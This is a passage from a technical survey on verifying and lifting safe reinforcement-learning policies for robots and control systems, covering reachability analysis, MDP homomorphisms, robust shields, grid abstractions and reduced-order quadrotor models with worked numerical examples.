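The most direct approach is to verify the finished network in a loop with the system it controls, but the verifiers that Anderson and colleagues tried in 2020 could not do this. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines the task by a set of initial states, a set of admissible perturbations, a network controller, a horizon of T steps and the unsafe states at each step. A proof therefore covers every initial state and perturbation in those sets, but only for T steps.

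Verification is difficult mainly because verifiers work with sets, and small overestimates of these sets grow with each pass around the control loop. Suppose a network has learned exactly the vehicle's shield, a = 0.5(d − 1.4), and the vehicle starts between 3 and 5 from the wall. A simple verifier treats the network as a black box and computes that a lies between 0.8 and 1.8. If it then combines every distance with every action, it computes a next distance between 1.0 and 4.4. The true range is 2.0 to 3.4, because the vehicle only drives 1.8 when it starts 5 from the wall. After a second step, the verifier's range is −0.7 to 4.8, so it cannot rule out a crash, although the controller is safe and the true range is 1.5 to 2.6.

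*Closing the Loop* uses branch and bound, which divides a problem into smaller ones when the bounds are too loose to settle it. If the verifier handles starting distances from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 separately, the first-step range shrinks from 1.0–4.4 to 1.5–3.9. More splits would narrow it further. The vehicle has only one state variable, but with ten, halving the range of each would produce 1,024 pieces.

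*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) identifies this growth with dimension as a central weakness of reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system can reach. Its algorithm improves performance by combining forward analysis from the initial states with backward analysis, but the paper describes forward analysis alone as already quite challenging for nonlinear systems. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that much recent work relies on reachability analysis because it scales better than the alternatives, although early tools often produced large overestimates.

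Network size is another limit. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), reachability methods based on network verification only work for controllers with hundreds of neurons, and directly verifying motion planners with millions is intractable. The paper's solution is to let the large planner propose a path and to verify a small controller that follows it. As in lifting, the safety proof depends on a simple component, and the large network can't run safely without it.

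### Training a decision tree on the verifier's counterexamples

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, verify learned decision trees, which are much easier to analyse than neural networks. A decision tree compares one state variable at a time with a threshold and ends in leaves that each specify an action. For example, a tree for the vehicle might drive 1 if d is above 4 and 0.5 otherwise. The verifier splits the starting range at 4 and treats each part separately. The part from 3 to 4 leads to distances from 2.3 to 3.7, and the part from 4 to 5 leads to distances from 2.8 to 4.2. These ranges are exact because the action is constant within each part. In systems with several variables, the dynamics can still cause overestimates, and the number of parts can grow at every step.

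If the proof fails, VESPA uses the failure to improve the tree. By the time the agent reaches a state where the verifier found a possible violation, it is too late to recover, so VESPA traces back through the actions that led there to earlier states. Half of the new training episodes start from these earlier states, and the rest start normally. The verifier then checks the new tree, and the cycle repeats. Earlier methods for repairing neural policies also train on counterexamples, but they use the states where the verifier finds the violations.

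Unlike REVEL and SAILR, VESPA trains without a shield, and it starts episodes in states that have led to failure, so it is suited to training in a simulator. Its proofs assume known, deterministic dynamics, so they don't cover a disturbance like the vehicle's.

On MountainCarContinuous, where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, "safe" means that the car provably reaches the goal within 200 steps. This is a goal-reaching property, not an invariance property. None of the 12 original trees passed, and on average the verifier proved success for only 55.7% of the small regions it had divided the starting positions into. Within five rounds of training, VESPA reached a full proof in 53 of 60 runs. An otherwise identical loop without the counterexamples succeeded in 46, so much of the improvement came from repeated training and verification. The average reward rose from 84 to 92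 with both methods.

CartPole tests invariance, because the pole must not fall and the cart must not leave its track. The original trees were verified for an average of 63.8 steps out of 200. VESPA raised this average to at least 92.7, or to at least 85.2 without counterexamples. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of VESPA's 48 runs, so the true figure may be higher, but no run produced a proof for all 200 steps. But reward fell from 496 to 423 with VESPA and to 477 without counterexamples. König and colleagues think this is because the new training episodes stopped at step 200, while reward is measured over 500 steps.

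König and colleagues also checked whether a high reward indicates safety on CartPole, where the agent earns reward for every step until it fails. They selected six tree-based policies with nearly the maximum reward, three of which imitated trained neural networks. All six passed verification for ten steps, the horizon of an earlier study, but none passed for 200, and one passed for only 27. A policy can fail verification and still be safe, so they searched for real failures and found them in two of the six. One of these policies failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of finding such a failure.

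## Lifting a policy from an abstract model to the full one

The lifts described so far enlarge the policy but keep the same states and actions. Lifting from an abstract model starts with a policy for a smaller process that merges many of the full system's states or actions. The merged states or actions may differ in ways that matter for safety.

### Homomorphisms and lifted policies

In *Approximate Homomorphisms*, Ravindran and Barto describe a grid world that is symmetric about its diagonal. Moving east from a cell A and moving north from its mirror image B both bring the agent one step closer to the goal. A smaller grid can therefore merge A and B into one cell, with a single abstract action that stands for "east" in A and "north" in B.

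The map from the full process to the small one is called an MDP homomorphism. It consists of a function f, which assigns an abstract state f(s) to each state s, and a function g_s for each state, which assigns an abstract action g_s(a) to each action a. Every abstract state and action must correspond to at least one full one. With a bar marking the abstract process, the map has to meet two conditions:

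R(s, a) = R̄(f(s), g_s(a)),

P̄(z | f(s), g_s(a)) = Σ P(s′ | s, a), summed over all s′ with f(s′) = z.

The first condition requires equal rewards. The second requires the probability of reaching the abstract state z to equal the total probability of reaching the full states merged into z. The grid world shows why g_s depends on the state, because no smaller exact model would exist if "east" had to mean the same thing in A and B.

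An abstract policy π̄ gives a probability to each abstract action ā. The lifted policy π↑ divides that probability among the full actions that map to ā:

Σ π↑(a | s) = π̄(ā | f(s)), summed over all a with g_s(a) = ā.

Ravindran and Barto divide it equally, which makes the lifted policy unique, but they note that any division satisfying this equation is sufficient.

With continuous actions, the sum becomes a condition on sets. Suppose a robot's action is a steering angle between −30 and 30 degrees, and the abstract action is only the size of the angle. If the abstract policy steers by between 10 and 20 degrees with probability 0.6, the lifted policy must give a total of 0.6 to the left turns and right turns of that size. Panangaden and colleagues write this as

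π↑(g_s⁻¹(β) | s) = π̄(β | f(s)),

where β is any measurable set of abstract actions and g_s⁻¹(β) is the set of full actions that map into it.

It is not obvious that such a policy always exists. Giving each set of full actions the probability of its image does not work, because "any left turn" and "any right turn" each cover every possible size and so would each have probability 1. Panangaden and colleagues instead prove existence by working with averages of functions on the full actions. The equation fixes the average of any function that depends only on the size of the angle. The Hahn–Banach theorem extends these averages to a much larger class of continuous functions without letting any average exceed the function's maximum, so a function with no negative values never has a negative average. The Riesz representation theorem then guarantees that these averages come from a probability distribution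 over the full actions, which is the lifted policy.

The proof as printed requires g_s to be continuous and a further condition, such as a closed and bounded set of actions, but the theorem allows any measurable g_s. Panangaden and colleagues also cite a 1963 result that covers a broad class of spaces. There are usually many lifts, and neither argument singles one out.

### Why every lift earns the same reward

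The value-equivalence theorem of Panangaden and colleagues applies to all of these lifts. If Q is the expected discounted reward after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on, then

Q(s, a) under π↑ = Q̄(f(s), g_s(a)) under π̄.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. With no steps left, both sides are zero. Suppose the two sides agree for m − 1 steps, and add one more at the start. The first condition makes the immediate rewards equal. The second condition gives the next abstract state the same distribution in both processes, and the lifting equation does the same for the next abstract action. The expected rewards over the remaining m − 1 steps are therefore equal too. As m grows, the totals converge to the two values of Q.

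The theorem holds for every abstract policy, and a companion result shows that the two processes have the same optimal values. An optimal abstract policy therefore lifts to an optimal full one. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) extends this to options, which are actions that last several steps. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines homomorphism differently, requiring only a linear relationship between the value functions of two Markov chains. These results concern reward, so they carry over to safety only if the reward captures everything that matters for safety.

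### Equal reward, unequal safety

Suppose a robot has to get past a pillar. It can go left or right, and either way it finishes the task with a reward of 1. It can also wait. The homomorphism maps left and right to one abstract action, "sideways", and merges the two end states. The abstract policy assigns probability 0.6 to "sideways" and 0.4 to waiting.

There is an open stairwell on the left, and entering it does not change the reward. If the lift always turns the abstract policy's sideways move into a move right, the robot enters the stairwell with probability 0. The probability is 0.6 if the lift always chooses left and 0.3 if it splits equally between the two. All three lifts satisfy the lifting equation and earn the same reward, so neither the theorem nor further training on this reward favors going right. If the robot faced five such pillars in a row, with one choice at each, the equal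 split would lead it into a stairwell at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

The merged end state contains both the stairwell and the safe floor, so if the abstract model labels that state safe, a safety proof in the model doesn't show that the policy is safe in the full system.

The repair is to make the abstraction preserve safety as well as reward. For an invariance property, f may merge two states only if both are unsafe or neither is. For an expected-cost constraint, the safety cost must satisfy the same condition as the reward:

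C(s, a) = C̄(f(s), g_s(a)).

The induction above works with costs in place of rewards, so the lifted policy has the same expected cost as the abstract one. For a chance constraint, the cost is 1 when a run first becomes unsafe and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The expected cost over T steps is then the probability of a violation, so every lift also has the same violation probability. In the pillar example, under the new condition, the model must distinguish the stairwell from the safe floor, and left and right become separate abstract actions.

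Conservative labels are also enough. If an abstract state is labeled unsafe whenever it contains an unsafe state, going sideways has an abstract risk of 0.6, which is an upper bound on the risk of every lift. However, the planner can then no longer determine that going right is harmless.

*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) builds cautious labels of this kind from experience. Its abstract model initially treats the whole state space as safe. When the agent finds an unsafe state, the method draws a box around it and labels the box unsafe. Some safe states may fall inside such boxes, up to a chosen rate, but no known unsafe state may fall outside them. To keep the model small, the method merges neighbouring boxes that have the same label and similar transition probabilities. It then extracts small parts of the model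 in which the agent breaks its risk limit, and the agent practises there offline. Compared with two standard algorithms, the method reduced violations during real exploration by an average of 40.3%. The agent still has to enter a dangerous region once before the model can label it, so the method offers no guarantee against the first violation.

### AlwaysSafe: an abstraction of the safety-relevant part

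An abstraction that preserves both reward and safety may be barely smaller than the full process. In *AlwaysSafe*, Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021) drop the requirement to preserve reward. They observe that most of a state's description often matters only for the reward. For example, a limit on how often a robot arm may move in a row does not depend on where the arm's target is. Their abstraction can merge two states if every action has the same cost in both and leads to each abstract state with the same probability.

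If several variables describe the state, an engineer can find such an abstraction by tracing influences backwards from the cost. The abstract state keeps the variables that affect the cost directly, the variables that affect those, and so on, and leaves out the rest. If every variable affects the cost directly or indirectly, the abstract state is as large as the full one.

Simão and colleagues assume that an expert supplies this abstract model and that it is correct. The agent doesn't know the rewards or the full dynamics. It must satisfy an expected-cost constraint both during and after training.

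Their running example shows what the abstract model can and cannot do. After one step, the agent is in situation X with probability p and in situation Y otherwise. Action a costs 1 in both. In X, only a earns a reward of 1, and in Y only the free action b does. The cost doesn't depend on the situation, so the abstract model merges X and Y. With p = 0.5 and a cost limit of 0.2 (numbers chosen here for illustration), three policies compare as follows:

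| Policy | Chance of a in X | Chance of a in Y | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract policy, lifted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Best full policy | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Full policy planned with p = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The lifted policy treats X and Y alike, so its cost is 0.2 whatever p is. The best full policy uses its whole cost allowance in X, where action a has some value. Dividing the allowance correctly requires knowing p, which the agent has to learn from experience. If its planner uses an estimate of 0.4 for p, the agent takes action a half the time in X, and the true cost is above the limit. The planner is optimistic about unknown quantities, which makes this mistake more likely because a lower p implies more reward.

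In the planner, Simão and colleagues compute the cost from the abstract model and add a constraint that links the two levels: the time spent in each abstract state-action pair must equal the total time spent in the full pairs merged into it. This does not solve the problem in the last row, where the planned cost is 0.2 but the real cost is not. Their poster on the method explains that the abstract policy is safe but may be suboptimal, while the full policy can become optimal but has no safety guarantee. AlwaysSafe therefore switches from a conservative policy to a greedy one during training. Simão and colleagues prove that it satisfies the cost constraint throughout if the abstract model is correct. In their experiments, it did so and eventually reached optimal performance.

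The limit applies to the average cost across runs, so an agent that meets it exactly in the example still incurs a cost of 1 in one run out of five.

### When the abstraction is inexact

Few real systems have exact symmetries. Suppose that in the grid world, moving east from A succeeds with probability 0.9 and moving north from B succeeds with probability 0.8. Ravindran and Barto allow a planner to merge the two anyway and use a weighted average, here 0.85. They call the result an approximate homomorphism, and they bound how much value a lifted policy can lose. If V* is the optimal value and V is the value of the optimal abstract policy after lifting, then in every state

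V* − V ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) · (K_r + (γ/(1 − γ)) · δ · K_p/2).

K_r is the largest error in the rewards. K_p is the largest error in the transition probabilities, summing the absolute errors over all next abstract states. δ is the range of the abstract rewards. In the grid world, the probabilities of succeeding and failing are each off by 0.05, so K_p is 0.1. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and no error in the rewards, the bound is 9. The largest possible value is 10, so the guarantee is very weak.

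The lifted policy may still do much better than this. Ravindran and Barto point out that it can even be optimal, because choosing the best action requires only that the actions' values be ranked correctly. A correct ranking is not enough to enforce a risk limit, because the violation probability itself has to be right.

A simpler bound applies to safety. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities of individual outcomes. Suppose the abstraction preserves the unsafe labels, and for every full state and action the true distribution over next abstract states is within total variation distance ε of the model's. Then the probability of a violation within T steps differs between the full system and the abstract model by at most Tε.

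The bound follows from running both processes side by side from the same abstract state. At each step, one can draw the two next states so that they differ with probability at most ε. Over T steps, the probability that the runs ever separate is at most Tε. If they never separate, either both violate safety or neither does, so their probabilities of violating safety differ by at most Tε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this difference is at most 0.1, so an abstract policy with a risk of 0.02 could have a risk of up to 0.12 after lifting.

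This bound isn't overly pessimistic. Suppose the model merges two states, one with a 0.002 chance of disaster per step and one with none, and uses the average of 0.001. Over 100 steps, the model predicts a risk of 9.5%. If the lifted policy spends all its time in the riskier state, the true risk is 18.1%, almost 9 percentage points higher.

Model error most weakens a proof that no run of the abstract model is unsafe. With an error of ε per step, the proof guarantees only that a run of T steps in the full model is safe with probability at least 1 − Tε. REVEL's worst-case model avoids this because it includes every possible next state, however unlikely.

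### A robust model with a shield

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to probabilities by giving each abstract state-action pair a set of possible transition distributions instead of one. This makes the abstract model a robust MDP, in which an adversary picks a distribution from the set at every step. For the merged cells of the grid world, the set could contain every distribution with a success probability from 0.8 to 0.9.

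The first ingredient is a function β that gives each abstract state an upper bound on the risk from there, assuming good actions and the worst distributions. It equals 1 in unsafe states, and in all others it must satisfy

β(s) ≥ min over a of (max over distributions in P(s, a) of E[β(s′)]).

This generalizes the inductive invariant. From any state where β is 0, some action leads only to states where β is 0, whatever the adversary does.

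The second ingredient is a violation budget, which starts at the permitted risk p. At each step the agent chooses an action and assigns a new budget to every possible next state. Each new budget must be at least the value of β in that state. The shield allows the choice if the expected new budget, under the worst distribution in the set, is no higher than the current one. If the agent randomizes, the shield averages over its choices. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this mechanism a shield, but it acts as a monitor because it restricts the agent's choices and has no policy of its own.

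For example, suppose the budget is 0.1 and a risky action leads to disaster with a probability between 0.02 and 0.05. Disaster requires a budget of 1. The agent can assign at most 0.0526 to survival, because 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.0526 is 0.1. If it survives, it can take the risky action once more, which leaves a budget of at most 0.0028, and the shield blocks a third attempt. The worst-case risk of two attempts is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and a third would raise it to 14.3%.

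The budget supplies the memory that a monitor needs to enforce a risk limit. It also explains how Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can prove that, under further conditions, every safe policy of the robust model passes the shield. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* shows that no component that only blocks actions can achieve this, but here the agent also divides its budget when it proposes an action, which commits it to how much risk it will take later.

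### Why the shield is sound on the full system

The soundness theorem covers a full system with infinitely many states, as long as the abstract model has finitely many. Any policy that obeys the shield violates the safety requirement with probability at most p, even if its choices depend on details that the abstract state leaves out. The shield needs only the abstract state and its own memory.

This holds because the budget starts at no more than p, and the rule keeps its expected value from rising under every distribution in the set, including the true one. The budget is 1 after a violation, so the probability of a safety violation by any given time is at most the expected budget at that time, which is at most p. A second part of the theorem ensures that the shield always leaves the agent an allowed choice. The argument would also hold for merged states that behave differently, if the set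 contains the true distribution for each of them.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate an interval for each one from samples. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, which computes exact confidence limits for a proportion, and divide the permitted error among all the transitions. With 10,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may miss the true value with probability 0.000005. If a disaster never occurs in 100 samples of an action, the upper limit for its probability is 12%. After 20,000 samples without a disaster, the limit is 0.06%. Sampling alone cannot rule out a transition, so the method needs either a list of the possible transitions or a known lower bound on the probability of every possible transition.

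The guarantee for the unknown system then holds with the same 95% confidence. As with the learned models described earlier, this confidence applies once, to the model, while the risk p applies to each run.

The model's inaccuracy still has a cost, but the agent pays it in reward. In the theorem on lost reward, the term Tε returns as Tη, where η is the largest total variation distance between the truth and any distribution in the learned set. For discounted rewards, the bound allows a loss equal to the largest conceivable difference in reward multiplied by at least

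γ^T + Tη/(κ + Tη).

Here κ is the margin by which some policy beats the safety requirement, and T can be chosen to minimize the result. With γ = 0.9, η = 0.001 and κ = 0.05, the best choice is T = 23. The bound then allows a loss of 40% of the largest possible difference, even if the theorem's other error terms are zero. The policy's safety doesn't depend on this bound being tight.

The theorem on lost reward also requires that the history of abstract states and actions determine the full history. AlwaysSafe's example breaks this condition because the shield can't distinguish X from Y. If taking action a counts as a violation and p is 0.2, the shield allows a with a probability of up to 0.2 in either situation. The agent can take a with probability 0.2 in X and always take b in Y, which earns a reward of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the lifted abstract policy and 0.7 for the best safe policy.

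### What the experiments found

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, and trained agents with a standard algorithm under four kinds of shield. One shield used the true probabilities, and another treated the most likely estimates as exact. The other two were robust shields, one with a known list of possible transitions and one with only a known minimum probability.

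Both robust shields met the required safety level wherever the method could construct them. The shield built on the most likely estimates often missed that level with small or moderate samples, even though its agents often earned high rewards, as in Pacman. The robust agents were cautious at first, but their rewards approached those of the agent with the true model as the samples increased. On a slippery version of Pacman, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the risk limit.

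The measurements are less convincing than the theorem. Each safety figure comes from 15 test episodes, averaged over three random seeds. A policy that violates safety in 10% of episodes has about a 21% chance of completing 15 without a violation. The method also needs samples of every action in every abstract state, including the dangerous ones. In the experiments, these samples came from a simulator, but a robot collecting them in the real world would have to do so before it had a shield.

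### Dividing a continuous space into cells

A common way to make a continuous system finite is to lay a grid over its state space. All the states in a cell become one abstract state, which behaves like a representative point in that cell. A planner finds a policy for the grid, and the lifted policy gives every state in a cell the action chosen for the cell's representative.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, prove how much safety this can lose. If the policy is safe for N steps with probability at least α on the grid, then on the original system the probability is at least

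α − N · h · M · μ · Δ.

Δ is the largest distance between two points in the same cell, M is the number of cells, and μ is the volume of the largest cell. The constant h is an upper bound on how quickly the probability density of the next state changes as the current state changes.

This is the Tε bound with an ε that the engineer can calculate. Two states in the same cell are at most Δ apart, so their transition densities differ by at most hΔ at any next state. Integrating over the safe region multiplies this difference by the region's volume, roughly Mμ for a regular grid. To guarantee a probability of α on the real system, the planner can aim for α plus the whole error term on the grid, as long as the sum stays below 1.

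The error term shrinks in proportion to the cell size, but it can start out very large. In an experiment by Schmid and colleagues, a simulated vehicle crosses a 10-by-10 square in 15 steps, with cells of 0.2 by 0.2. The random disturbance has a variance of 0.025 in each direction, which makes h at least 24. The error term is then about 100 per unit of safe area, but the guarantee is useful only if the total error is below 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee at this resolution, and the evidence that these policies are safe comes from 1,000 simulated runs of each.

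In those simulations, with a required success probability of 0.6, the standard formulation saved energy by sometimes abandoning the task and staying near the start. Schmid and colleagues instead minimize the cost of the successful runs alone. On a course with a narrow slit, this reduced the average cost of a successful run from 16.23 to 14.31, because the vehicle used the permitted risk to take a shortcut.

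When disturbances are bounded, a grid need not weaken the guarantee. Suppose the vehicle facing the wall rounds its distance to the centre of a cell 0.1 wide, so the shield uses a value that is off by up to 0.05. The original shield, a = 0.5(d − 1.4), could then leave the vehicle at 0.975, just inside the unsafe zone. Moving the target point from 1.4 to 1.45 corrects this and makes the interval from 1 to 5 an inductive invariant again. Because the worst case now includes the rounding error, the guarantee holds for every run, however long.

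Either way, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 50 cells per variable, two variables need 2,500 cells and ten need almost 10¹⁷. Engineers therefore simplify the physics for most machines instead of gridding the full state.

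## Lifting a policy from a simplified physical model to the full machine

Engineers often simplify a machine's physical model by leaving out its fastest dynamics. A quadrotor moves sideways by tilting, so a full model has to describe how the tilt changes. A reduced-order model instead assumes that the aircraft reaches any commanded tilt instantly. Many robots already take commands at this level. *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (2024) notes that one can often send a robot "joystick" commands without knowing how its tracking controller works.

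Leaving out even a few variables saves a lot of computation. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that grid methods for computing the largest safe set are practical on standard hardware for up to about six state variables. But a real aircraft takes time to tilt, and a policy trained on the reduced model, which leaves out this delay, has not learned to allow for it.

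### The cascade assumption

Rabiei and colleagues bound how much safety this delay can cost. Their example is a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The outer state consists of its position and velocity, and the inner state consists of its pitch angle θ and the rate at which the pitch changes. With thrust F, mass m and gravity g, the aircraft accelerates by

(F/m) sin θ horizontally and (F/m) cos θ − g vertically.

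The system is a cascade because the influence runs one way. The pitch affects how the aircraft moves, but its position and velocity do not affect the pitch. Two assumptions make this precise:

1. The next inner state depends only on the current inner state and on the turning moment that the rotors apply.
2. If the actual pitch equals the commanded one, the full model and the reduced model give every next outer state the same probability.

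The two models then differ only because of tracking error. On a real aircraft, the first assumption holds only approximately, since airflow at high speed can also push the nose up or down.

The policy takes only the outer state as input. It outputs a thrust and a desired pitch, which the reduced model applies immediately. On the full machine, a low-level controller sets the turning moment based on the difference between the desired and actual pitch, to bring the actual pitch to the desired one. The lifted policy is the original policy combined with this controller, and the learned part needs no further training.

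### Training on the reduced model

The aircraft must satisfy a chance constraint, which requires it to stay in the safe set at every step up to T with probability at least 1 − δ. In training, Rabiei and colleagues look for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. Any policy that meets this stricter limit also meets the chance constraint, because every unsafe run contains at least one unsafe step.

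The training algorithm subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for every unsafe step. It raises λ while the measured safety cost is above the limit and lowers λ, but never below zero, while the cost is under the limit.

### The theorem

For the full machine, Rabiei and colleagues prove that

Pr(safe at every step from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ − (L/(1 − α))(e₀ + βD).

The symbols have the following meanings:

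- δ is the limit on the expected number of unsafe steps in the reduced model.
- e₀ is the expected tracking error at the start, measured as a weighted distance between the actual and the commanded inner state.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the tracking error that can remain after one step. A fast controller has a small α.
- β is the amount of new tracking error that each unit of change in the command can cause.
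- D is an upper bound on the expected total of all the command's changes during the run.
- L converts tracking error into probability. If two pitches differ by x, the resulting distributions over the next outer state differ by at most Lx in total variation distance.

The proof follows the error through four steps:

1. The expected tracking error at each step is at most α times the previous error plus β times the latest change in the command. An old error therefore fades geometrically, while every new change adds to it.
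2. By the definition of L, a tracking error of e makes the next outer state's distribution differ from the reduced model's by at most Le.
3. These differences add up over the run. This is the Tε bound for abstract models, except that ε now changes from step to step.
4. A unit of error contributes 1 + α + α² + … over the run, which is at most 1/(1 − α). The initial error contributes e₀ units and the command changes contribute at most βD, so the total difference is at most (L/(1 − α))(e₀ + βD). The probability of a safe run can fall by no more than that.

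The published proof has a gap in the second step. It bounds the largest mismatch over all possible commands by the average tracking error, but a command far from the current pitch can produce a much larger mismatch than the average. *Transfer Learning for a Class of Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2024) uses a similar step to bound lost reward instead of lost safety. According to its appendix, the step requires the actual inner state to be independent of the commanded one. They are not independent, because the controller's purpose is to make the actual state follow the commanded one.

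We can repair the theorem by running the two models side by side, as in the argument for the Tε bound. As long as their outer states agree, the policy gives both the same command, and the probability that they separate at the next step is at most L times the current tracking error. Averaging over runs of the full machine gives a bound of L times the expected tracking error without assuming independence, and the final bound is unchanged.

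### Three illustrations

The following cases use invented values, with δ = 0.05, L = 0.2, e₀ = 0.02 and β = 0.1 throughout. If the error is in radians, e₀ is about one degree.

| Case | α | D | Lost probability | Guaranteed probability of a safe run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast controller, steady commands | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.922 |
| Slow controller, steady commands | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
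| Slow controller, restless commands | 0.9 | 5 | 1.04 | none |

In the first case, L/(1 − α) is 0.4 and e₀ + βD is 0.07, so the loss is 0.028. The slower controller makes L/(1 − α) five times as large. In the third case, the formula gives −0.09, which provides no guarantee.

An engineer can compensate for a moderate loss by training with a smaller δ. In the second case, lowering δ to 0.01 raises the guarantee to 0.85, though even stricter training can't raise it above 0.86. No choice of δ can compensate for the loss in the third case.

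The loss depends on the horizon T only indirectly, through D, which sums the command's changes over the whole run. A policy that shifts its pitch command by 0.05 radians (about three degrees) at every step reaches D = 5 after 100 steps, or five seconds with the quadrotor's time step of 0.05 seconds. The guarantee therefore lasts only if the commands settle, as they might when the aircraft reaches its goal and hovers.

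The value of β is also optimistic. In the 2024 paper, Rabiei and colleagues analyse a simple attitude controller for which β is 1. When the command jumps, the aircraft has not yet moved, so the whole jump becomes tracking error. Removing this error would require giving the controller the next command in advance. With β = 1, the guarantee falls from 0.922 to 0.742 in the first case and disappears in the second.

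L depends on how noisy the machine is. Near hover, a pitch error of x radians changes the quadrotor's horizontal velocity by about 0.49x metres per second in one time step. If each step also adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ metres per second to the velocity, L is roughly 0.2/σ. An L of 0.2 corresponds to random jolts of about one metre per second, twenty times a second. With jolts of 0.1 metres per second, L is about 2 and the guarantee in the first case is 0.67. Less noise makes the guarantee worse because it makes the two models easier to tell apart. Without noise, even a tiny pitch error always leads to a different next state, so no finite L exists.

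### Commands and tilt on the real machine

D has to be measured on the full machine, where the policy reacts to the consequences of imperfect tracking. If the aircraft tilts too late and overshoots, the policy commands a correction, which may also arrive late. In the 2024 simulations, weaker controllers coincided with larger swings in the commanded angle. A slow controller can therefore weaken the guarantee in two ways, through α and through D. A penalty during training on the reduced model can discourage abrupt commands, but this training doesn't show how the policy will behave on the full machine. Rabiei and colleagues leave to future work a strict limit on command changes during deployment.

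The safe set also leaves out attitude, since it contains only positions and velocities. A quadrotor that flips over without leaving the permitted area therefore counts as safe. A designer can restrict the commanded pitch to a permitted range, but as Rabiei and colleagues point out, a safe command doesn't imply a safe pitch. For example, a standard second-order controller with a damping ratio of 0.2 overshoots a sudden command by 53%, so a 20-degree command tilts the aircraft by almost 31 degrees.

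*Safe-Ballbot* (2026) addresses this problem for a ballbot, a robot that balances on a single ball and has to lean to accelerate. The low-level controller has a safety condition on the lean, and the planner's acceleration limit is derived from the lean this condition permits. The limit therefore excludes accelerations that would require the robot to lean too far.

### The quadrotor experiments

Rabiei and colleagues tested the lift on a simulated 1-kilogram quadrotor. It had to fly to the point (9, 9) without letting its horizontal position exceed 9. The goal therefore lay on the edge of the safe set, and any horizontal overshoot was a violation. The policy earned a bonus for arriving within a small circle, half of which was unsafe.

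The tests varied the low-level controller's natural frequency, which sets its speed, from 2 to 12 radians per second, and its damping ratio, which sets how strongly it suppresses oscillation, from 0.2 to 1.0. The aircraft flew from 100 starting states for each combination. Horizontal positions ranged from 1 to 8, heights from 1 to 9, and velocities were up to 1 in each direction. The aircraft always started level and not rotating.

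Violations occurred only when the controller's natural frequency was at most 5 and its damping ratio at most 0.6. With all other controllers, the policy completed all 100 flights safely. The average tracking error was also highest for slow, weakly damped controllers. So a policy trained without a delay in tilting could fly the full machine safely, provided that the controller under it was fast enough or well enough damped.

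This agrees with the theorem's prediction that better tracking preserves more safety, but it doesn't test the bound. Rabiei and colleagues report no values of L, α, β or D for any controller, so the measured probability can't be compared with a guaranteed one. The simulator's published equations also contain no noise, so the assumption about L fails for the system in the experiment. A policy that fails in 2.5% of flights, the tolerance chosen for training, still has an 8% chance of completing 100 flights without a violation.

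The training limit also differs from the theorem's. The implementation discounts later violations and divides their sum by the number of steps, so it limits the share of time spent in the unsafe area instead of the number of unsafe steps. With a tolerance of 0.025, every 40-step episode, which lasts two seconds, could contain one violation without breaking this limit. For episodes of that length or longer, meeting the training limit doesn't bound the probability of a violation, even in the reduced model. Rabiei and colleagues argue that the discounted cost stays close to the undiscounted one because the discount factor is near 1, but this doesn't account for the division.

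### Enlarging the obstacles instead

Control theorists instead account for tracking error by adding a margin to the plan. If the machine provably always stays within some distance of the planned path, the planner can keep the path at least that far from every obstacle. Suppose the vehicle facing the wall always stays within 0.3 of its planned position. If the planner treats every distance from the wall below 1.3 as unsafe, the real vehicle stays at least 1 away.

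*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a framework that computes such a distance, called the tracking-error bound, along with a controller that enforces it. The longer version, also titled *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021), gives the full theory. The framework treats tracking as a game in which the full model pursues the simplified one and tries to keep the largest distance between them small, while the simplified model, helped by the wind, tries to escape. The solution gives the largest error that can occur if the pursuer plays as well as possible. A real planner isn't trying to escape, but assuming the worst makes the bound valid for any plan, including plans around obstacles that were unknown when the bound was computed.

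During the flight, the machine may use any tracking controller while the error is well within the bound. As in a guarded lift, a monitor checks the error and, when it gets close to the bound, switches to the controller from the game, which has a proof.

Chen and colleagues simulated three pairs of models:

| Full model | Simplified model | Proven bound | Largest error in simulation | Computing time in advance |
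|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 5 variables | Car with fixed speed, 3 variables | 0.065 | below 0.05 while the game's controller acted | 23 hours |
| Quadrotor, 10 variables | Point with commanded velocity, 3 variables | 0.9 m | below 0.9 m | 12 hours |
| Quadrotor, 8 variables | Point with commanded acceleration, 4 variables | grows with time, at least 1.11 m | below 0.45 m | 30 hours |

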